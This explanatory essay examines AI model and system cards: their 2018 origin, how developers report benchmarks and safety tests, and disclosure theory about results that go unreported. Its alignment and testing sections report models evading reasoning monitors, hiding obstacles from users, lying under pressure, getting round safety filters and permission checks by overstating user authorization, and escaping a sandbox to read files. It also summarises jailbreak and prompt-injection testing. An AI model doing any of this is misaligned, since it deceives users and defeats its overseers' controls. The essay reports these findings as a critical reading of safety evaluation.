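# Model Cards as a Source of Information on AI Performance and Safety

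## What model cards are and where they came from

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model reports the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. For the most capable models, the card has grown into a system card, a longer document that also covers the filters and usage rules of the product around the model, and the safety tests behind the decision to release it. These documents are the main public record of how well a leading model performs and how its developer checked it for dangerous abilities. The developer writes them, chooses the tests and runs most of the tests itself.

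### The 2018 proposal

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a paper that nine researchers, mostly at Google, circulated in 2018 and presented at a conference the next January. They complained that developers released trained models with very little information about how well they worked, or for whom, and that faults came to light only once people were using the products. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Older industries had faced the same problem. Crash testers began using dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.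 In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

The remedy was a record of one or two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What the developer should put there |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
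| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, any decision thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, and otherwise at least the spread of groups in the data |
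| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life and health, possible harms and steps against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use |

Most of this is ordinary good documentation, but the sections on metrics and results are more demanding. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results disaggregated, or broken down by group or condition instead of given as one average, and they wanted this for combinations of groups as well as single ones. They illustrated the point with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company with many women in secretarial jobs and many Black people in its factories could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so separate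 breakdowns by sex and race would both have looked acceptable.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asks developers, in its template, to explain their choice of metric, the quantity a tester computes from the results. It gives the example of a surveillance camera, whose operators care most that it doesn't miss anyone, while the people being filmed care most that it doesn't wrongly pick them out. Because the two groups want different error rates featured, the paper recommends reporting all of them and noting which ones the developer put first and why.

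### The smile detector

To show a finished card, Mitchell and colleagues wrote one for a small classifier that labels a face in a photograph as smiling or not smiling. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier produces a score, and a face counts as smiling if the score passes a decision threshold of 0.5. It can then go wrong in two ways, by finding a smile that is not there (a false positive) or by missing one that is (a false negative). The card contains four error rates, which set those mistakes against different totals:

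- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as unsmiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At the 0.5 threshold, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. The breakdown by age and gender was more informative. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so when the classifier labelled an older man as smiling, it was unusually likely to be wrong. Men overall had a higher false negative rate, meaning the classifier missed more of their smiles. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and was best suited to uses where finding a smile matters more than ruling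 one out, such as an app that picks out happy moments from a photo album.

A classifier can have the same false positive and false negative rates in two groups but different false discovery rates, the share of its positive predictions that are wrong. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 photographs it mislabels 10% of the unsmiling faces and misses 10% of the smiling ones. If 500 people in the first group are smiling, it finds 450 of them and adds 50 false smiles, so the false discovery rate is 10%. If only 200 are smiling in the second group, it finds 180 and adds 80 false smiles, so the rate is 31%. A developer could accurately report either the first two rates, which are identical across the groups, or the false discovery rate, which is about three times as high in the second group. The choice also implies a view of fairness, because equal false positive and false negative rates across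 groups are one formal definition of it, called equality of odds.

Each rate on the card came with a 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how much the rate could have varied by chance with the choice of test photographs. The intervals were calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results. They matter more when results are broken down into smaller groups, because each rate is then based on fewer photographs.

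The card could not report differences in performance by race or skin type, the disparity that had done most to prompt the proposal, because CelebA had no labels for either. It lists this under caveats, as the template specifies, but a reader learns only that the disparity was not measured. The paper's second example, a card for a Google-affiliated tool that scores online comments for toxicity, compared two versions of the same model. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. A card's results therefore apply to a particular version of a model and go out of date when the next is released.

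### Readers, and a warning

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for general users, model developers comparing their work with others', software developers building products on a model, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people with enough expertise to suggest changes. They also included people whom a model affects without their consent, who might use a card to seek redress. It is hard to see how one document could serve all these readers. A company's engineer needs the threshold and the confidence interval, while someone turned down for a job by an automated system needs to know in a sentence or two whether the model works for people like them.

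*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) warned that because the format was flexible, a card's usefulness and accuracy depended on "the integrity of the creator(s)". It considered cards unlikely, at least in the near term, to become standardized enough to prevent misleading accounts of results, whether deliberate or accidental. It therefore recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. In 2025, *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al.), from the software company Red Hat, still found no standard structure or format and expected the lack of one to confuse buyers comparing products.

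### From short card to long card

Model cards reached general-purpose language models the same year the paper came out. In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text on any subject, and put a model card next to the code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company took the card's format from Mitchell and colleagues and drew on its own qualitative probes of the model for gender, racial and religious bias, which it called "not comprehensive". The grid of error rates by group did not carry over, because GPT-2 did not have a single task with a right answer for each input, as a smile detector does for each photograph.

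The term "system card" came from a different problem. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype system card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a card for a single model gives an incomplete picture because models seldom work alone. The same image classifier may help flag harmful content in one product and choose which posts people see in another. Meta later issued 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram, written for lay readers as well as experts. These cards have little in common with the documents now usually called system cards.

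OpenAI had meanwhile written a document, dated April 2022, on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it under the file name "system-card", so the company was using the label before its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 made it familiar. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI named both model cards and system cards as its inspiration and explained that it would often look at the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A commenter in *GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put the card at 60 pages.

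The contents had changed along with the length. OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk, including false statements, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and economic effects. It had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, and it compared an early version that had few safeguards with the version it launched. Some results were rates of the familiar kind. On a public set of text snippets that tend to draw out abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. Many others were sample exchanges that OpenAI described as cherry-picked to illustrate particular concerns, so they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

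OpenAI left out some of what Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. The card's companion document, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The 2018 template had allowed for trade secrets but still called for a minimum account of the training data. For social bias, the template called for error rates by group, whereas OpenAI described its new evidence as qualitative. The GPT-4 card gave much more detail than the 2018 template called for on what could go wrong and what the company had done about it, but less on how the model was made. Later cards continued this trend, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages.

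### Neighbouring documents

Anyone looking for a model's test results now has to know which document to open. Google distinguishes between the documents most explicitly. In its June 2025 model card for *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, it explains that model cards give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, while technical reports are "similar to academic papers" and cover capabilities and benchmark results in more detail.

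Google publishes separate reports that each apply its safety framework to one model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). For each, Google presents its evidence and judges whether the model has reached a defined threshold. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none and deemed the model acceptable to deploy. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the safety reports contain the full results and the model cards summarize them.

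Other companies divide the material differently. Anthropic includes the tests under its safety framework as a chapter of the system card and also issues separate risk reports. Its documentation site lists the system cards under the heading "Model cards". Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a transparency note, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) distinguishes model cards from documents such as datasheets and dataset nutrition labels, which describe the data that goes into a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counts white papers, code repositories and blog posts among the other places where developers publish information. A result missing from a card may therefore be in another document, and comparing a Google model card with an Anthropic system card means comparing a summary with a full report.

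### Benchmarks, settings and who runs the test

Most of the numbers in a model card come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The metric is what the tester computes, such as the share of tasks solved or the share of harmful requests refused. Scores can depend heavily on the set of tasks, as Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results for Gemini 3 Pro show. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's benchmark and none of the 13 in the second. The second figure includes only challenges solved "end-to-end" and does not count partial progress.

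Test settings are the conditions of a run, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. For its multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, Google shuffled the answer options and put each question to the model several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run and can be biased by the order of the options. Settings are easy to misreport even in good faith. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change in grading that the company had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Differences in settings also make it harder to compare models from different companies. Anthropic takes most of its figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so two scores in the same row of a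 table may come from tests run under different conditions.

Developers run and report first-party evaluations of their own models, while outsiders run third-party evaluations. The GPT-4 card included an early third-party evaluation. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. In Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, outside groups used their own methods, and the company describes their work as independent of Google. But the company chose the groups, gave them an earlier version of the model than the one it released, and wrote the public account of their findings.

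## What recent cards from leading developers report

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser versions of those safeguards. Astra and Sol are two different models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

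Both companies had published cards for the preceding versions in the first days of September, and these show how a current system card divides its space among topics. The table lists the main chapters of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Chapter | Pages | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive summary | 4 | Main findings of each chapter, good and bad |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data in outline, who ran the tests |
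| Safety framework tests | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research, risk from misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Behaviour as an agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser |
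| Alignment | 49 | Deception, rule-breaking, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | Signs of distress in the model, and its stated preferences |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmark scores in coding, science, office work and other fields |

Capability scores fill about a fifth of these pages. The description of the training data takes up less than one page and reports a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models.

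OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance, with 23 pages on alignment and 28 on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can catch misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The assessment of dangerous capabilities does not start until page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later, puts that assessment near the front, so anyone comparing the two cards has to look for it in different places.

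### Capability benchmarks

The cards' evidence on capability consists almost entirely of scores, compared with those of an earlier model or a competitor's. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on more than thirty benchmarks, from software engineering to legal work and protein design, and they beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most of them. On agentic coding tasks, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

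The first nine chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card do not cover general ability in coding or mathematics. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the headline scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can often raise its score by working longer, but Astra scored higher in about half the time. These times come from what OpenAI calls latency simulations, not from customers' work.

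### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

OpenAI reports a safe completion rate for harmful requests, which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within company policy. The test conversations resemble difficult ones from real use, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It tests the model without the finished product's filters. It also checks whether the model refuses legitimate requests, and found that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors on both measures. In a related test with images, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, but OpenAI describes the drop as not statistically significant.

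Choosing the cases this way favours the newer model. If a developer collects conversations that its current models handle badly, those models will get low scores, and a successor can score higher even if it fails just as often on other conversations. OpenAI makes a similar point about its test of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI calls the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected". Astra might also have learned to resist only the attackers used in its training. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of that training. It reported the results with 95% confidence intervals, as Mitchell and colleagues had recommended for the first model cards.

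In a second jailbreak test, the attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is stricter than an average over single attempts and more realistic, because a real attacker can keep trying. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

Anthropic called its own results for Mythos 5.1 mixed. When a harmful request came in a single message, the model gave an undesirable response somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports tests of that model as an agent without the extra safeguards of the finished product. Of all the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and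 refused malicious requests least often. A model that complies more readily will tend to do so for both kinds of user, so a card that reported only the help with legitimate work would have made the model look better than it was.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers use the scores to help decide whether the model has reached a level defined in their safety framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports OpenAI's verdicts for the two GPT-6.2 models. Both reached "Critical", the higher of two levels, in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public to reach High in AI self-improvement, a level Sol did not reach. OpenAI explains that a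 model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

Anthropic defines two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, partly because of a trial with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

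The trial produced several kinds of evidence, and they point in different directions:

- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. For the earlier Opus 5.5, the equivalent estimate was 8.4 days.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
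- Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

By the first two measures, the model saves experts a great deal of time, more than its predecessor did, but what they produce with it is still not very workable by the last two. Anthropic put more weight on the last two, and Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but he complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. He describes the process as "a function of vibes", in which the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have gone up enough.

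A test of political manipulation shows how much a developer's conclusions can depend on its judgment. Anthropic asked a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classified the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both are sensible reasons for doubt. But the simulated targets would have been just as unrealistic if the score had fallen below the range, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would then have called the test inconclusive too.

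### Alignment tests

Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. The evidence is more varied than in other chapters and includes scores from staged situations, counts of incidents in real use and sample transcripts. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and measured how often they attacked something outside the permitted target. According to the launch page, Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

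Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to clarify how this last test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The qualification matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. Readers who saw only the launch page or the original card would have had less reason to question whether the result applied to other settings.

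The GPT-6.2 card contains several unfavorable findings. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. This is a serious fault in an agent, because the user may think unfinished work is finished. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The company's summary, as Mowshowitz relays it, also lists weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting the threshold at which the models refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz considers even the unchanged scores bad news, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge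 to grow.

Anthropic has disclosed comparable findings about Mythos 5.1. In an automated audit that scores the model's conduct across many staged conversations, it behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to lie when the harm seemed low. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found cases where it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many cases there were, since 0.01% of ten million completions would be a thousand.

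For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic added a measure based on the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines this measure. An AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

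Developers tend to publish findings like these with a reason not to worry. Anthropic notes that the workarounds served the user's task, not an independent goal of the model's. OpenAI reports the weaker jailbreak resistance and the remedy in the same sentence. The reasons may well be right, but usually only the developer has the evidence for them. The disclosures are still valuable because they are specific enough for an outsider to ask about again when the next card comes out.

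### Outside testing

Anthropic acknowledges in the introduction to the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the tests in-house. In the GPT-6 Astra card, fewer than three of the alignment chapter's 23 pages cover tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Another section covers the institute's work on monitorability.

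The terms of such work affect what a reader can conclude from it. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, assessed whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR (2026) states in a note on its independence that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version in the card. METR's conclusions are given as prose judgments. It believed that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

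METR based the first of these conclusions mainly on the model's strong performance in one test, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, so part of the outside evidence came from the company being assessed. METR's observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the card appeared, and concern an early snapshot of the model. METR refers readers to a later report on AI research at Anthropic, which it wrote with access to much more internal information.

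Outsiders also find things that the developer has not. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it reported this for transparency.

### The release decision

Developers use the card to argue in prose for releasing a model, citing the test results as support. They do not usually hold back a model that reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI announced in the same card that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it was releasing the model that day. Because the model had reached that level, OpenAI encrypted its stored versions, required staff to run alignment tests before using it internally and introduced monitoring for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. A reader judging the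 release therefore has to assess these safeguards as well as the results of testing the model without them.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The card covers this update in three pages. The full argument takes up about sixty pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Readers who disagree with the "low" estimate need the longer document to identify which claim they reject.

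The verdicts can also depend on small differences. Anthropic assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own research, and in September it reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that the acceleration was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times. He objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. Because METR's central estimate is so close to 2 and its range extends well past it, the decision depends heavily on how one defines and measures the pace of research.

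### Two figures, from test to published number

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out how to play unfamiliar games. The score measures efficiency relative to people, as its label in Free Systems' online index *Model Cards* indicates, rather than the share of games or levels solved. The Next Web (2026) quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. He described this as "effectively reaching human parity".

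The figures of 99.9% and 96% are compatible if a model gets no extra credit for beating the human baseline. Suppose each level counts equally and has a maximum score of 100. Astra would then have scored 100 on 96% of the levels and needed an average of 97.5 on the rest to reach 99.9 overall, so it would have come very close to the human baseline even where it fell short. The score would also be the same whether Astra beat people narrowly or by a wide margin, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of them Astra might be.

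The second figure comes from OpenAI's test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's request. OpenAI reports that robustness to automated attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a system the company built to attack its own models, and robustness is the defender's success rate averaged per query to the model. The table shows which settings OpenAI states in the text around each number.

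| Setting | ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | Prompt injection: 99.79% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Named only | Described, with the type of attack |
| Metric | Not explained | Stated |
| Earlier model for comparison | Not given | Score given, model not named |
| Number of levels or attacks | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts allowed | Not given | Not given |
| Reasoning effort and tools | Not given | Not given |
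| Margin of error | Not given | Not given |
| Product safeguards on or off | Not given | Not given |
| Overlap between test and training | Not given | Similar attacker used in training; no word on whether this one was new to the model |

The missing settings could change what the second number means. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used for the test. In the jailbreak section, it states that half the prompts came from an attacker that Astra had not been trained against, but it gives no such assurance here. The number of attempts also matters. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or from about one query in 27 to one in 480. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 98% at the old rate. Real attempts are not independent, so these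 are only rough guides, but they show both a large improvement and a remaining weakness that is easy to overlook when the result is given as "99.79%".

Numbers also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised its scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the original tests with a faulty configuration. It has also removed a chart comparing metrics, because it thought the chart was confusing, and updated some of the alignment tests. In June, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high", and fixed several charts that had the wrong model's name. Both companies list such changes in a log at the front of the card. Anyone quoting a figure should therefore note the date of the version it came from.

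### Length and comparison

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards collected in September 2026, along with related launch pages and evaluation reports. The cards total roughly 476,000 words, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Campsie, Hall and wisdom also give an average of about 30,700 words for "the system cards". This must cover only the longer documents that developers call system cards, and not the shorter model cards, because the average across all 22 documents is about 21,600 words. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, is about 28,000 words by the count of Free Systems, the newsletter behind the project, which is still below the average for system cards.

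Despite its size, the collection contained little evidence for comparing models directly. Developers differ in whether they concentrate on capability benchmarks, safety tests or the reasons for release, and they report anywhere from a handful of quantitative tests to dozens. Campsie and colleagues found that even developers who use the same benchmark may differ in the amount of reasoning they allow, the subset of tasks or the software around the model. The index has since grown to 28 models from nine developers, and 16 of the models are from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind has two entries, the more recent of which is Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have one each, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. xAI also has one, Grok 4.6, which is the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. Word counts can mislead here too, because Google puts much of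 its safety evidence in separate reports.

Comparison over time is difficult even within one company. Developers replace old tests with harder ones as models approach full marks. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. It also warns that readers should generally not compare the card's new safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, grading and test data have changed. The card's scores for older models may come from later versions than those originally tested. Readers can therefore safely compare scores only within the current card, between models that OpenAI has chosen.

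Even practised readers skip parts of long model cards. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that at that length you have to say "okay sure" and pass over things. Anthropic's September card for the next version was about a third shorter. Campsie and colleagues went much further, trying to fit the most useful facts about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card, with a few benchmark scores and a short note on strengths and weaknesses. This makes models easy to browse but leaves no room for the test settings, so readers may again be comparing scores from unlike tests.

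Most readers benefit more from a good summary than from a shorter card. The summaries in these Anthropic and OpenAI cards include bad news. Anthropic's four-page summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the sandbox incident, the drop in honesty under pressure and the inconclusive manipulation test. OpenAI lists the decline in Astra's monitorability fifth among seven points at the front of its card. The remaining pages are mainly for specialists who want to check how a test worked, and the text around the prompt injection figure is too short for them.

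## What disclosure theory predicts about reported and missing results

The cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain some unflattering results, but readers cannot see what a developer has left out. Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and cannot lie about it, but can choose how much to reveal. Their models show when a buyer can safely assume that missing information is unfavorable, and how badly a buyer can misjudge the product by ignoring what is missing.

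### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but any statement has to be true. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more could have promised more and charged a higher price. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller with any apples in the box therefore does best to state the exact number.

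Economists call this process unraveling because one group of sellers after another stops benefiting from silence. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The others average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 for anyone who stays silent, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above that level reveal their grades too. This continues until only students at the very bottom have no reason to reveal.

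Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. Buyers who understand his motives assume that anything he leaves out is unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to report everything relevant to the purchase.

The argument rests on five premises:

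- The seller's statements are true, and buyers can check them.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the sceptical conclusion.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which news is good.

Milgrom pointed out that the second premise is demanding. In his model, the buyer can verify facts about the product and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but he left that to others.

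### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, so silence could mean bad news or no news. Investors then treat silence as only a mildly bad sign, and they cannot tell managers with bad news from those with none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

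The same model works for a test score. Suppose that every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the developer has a result with probability p. Otherwise it has not run the test and has no way to prove that. The developer wants readers to think as well of the model as possible, so it publishes a score only if the score is higher than what readers would assume from silence. The cut-off, T, must therefore equal the readers' estimate for a model with no published score. Silence covers two cases:

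- The developer has no result. This has probability 1 − p, and the model's true score averages 0.5.
- The developer has a result below T. This has probability pT, and the score averages T/2.

The readers' estimate is the weighted average of the two:

T = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

This simplifies to pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is T = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

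| Chance that a result exists (p) | Developer withholds scores below | Chance that readers see no score | Share of missing scores that hide a low result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | 0% | Approaching 100% |

When readers are 90% sure that a result exists, the developer withholds the worst 24% of its results. Even when they are 99% sure, it still withholds the worst 9%.

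These figures apply when readers adjust correctly for missing results. If readers instead assume an average score of 0.5 whenever a result is missing, the developer can withhold every score below 0.5. At p = 0.9, the models without a published score would then average about 0.30, and readers would overrate them by about 0.20.

A missing result is ambiguous if the test might have failed, just as it is if the test might never have been run. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but says nothing about low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI tests can also fail for innocent reasons, as OpenAI's faulty HealthBench configuration showed, so a developer could have a good explanation for a missing score.

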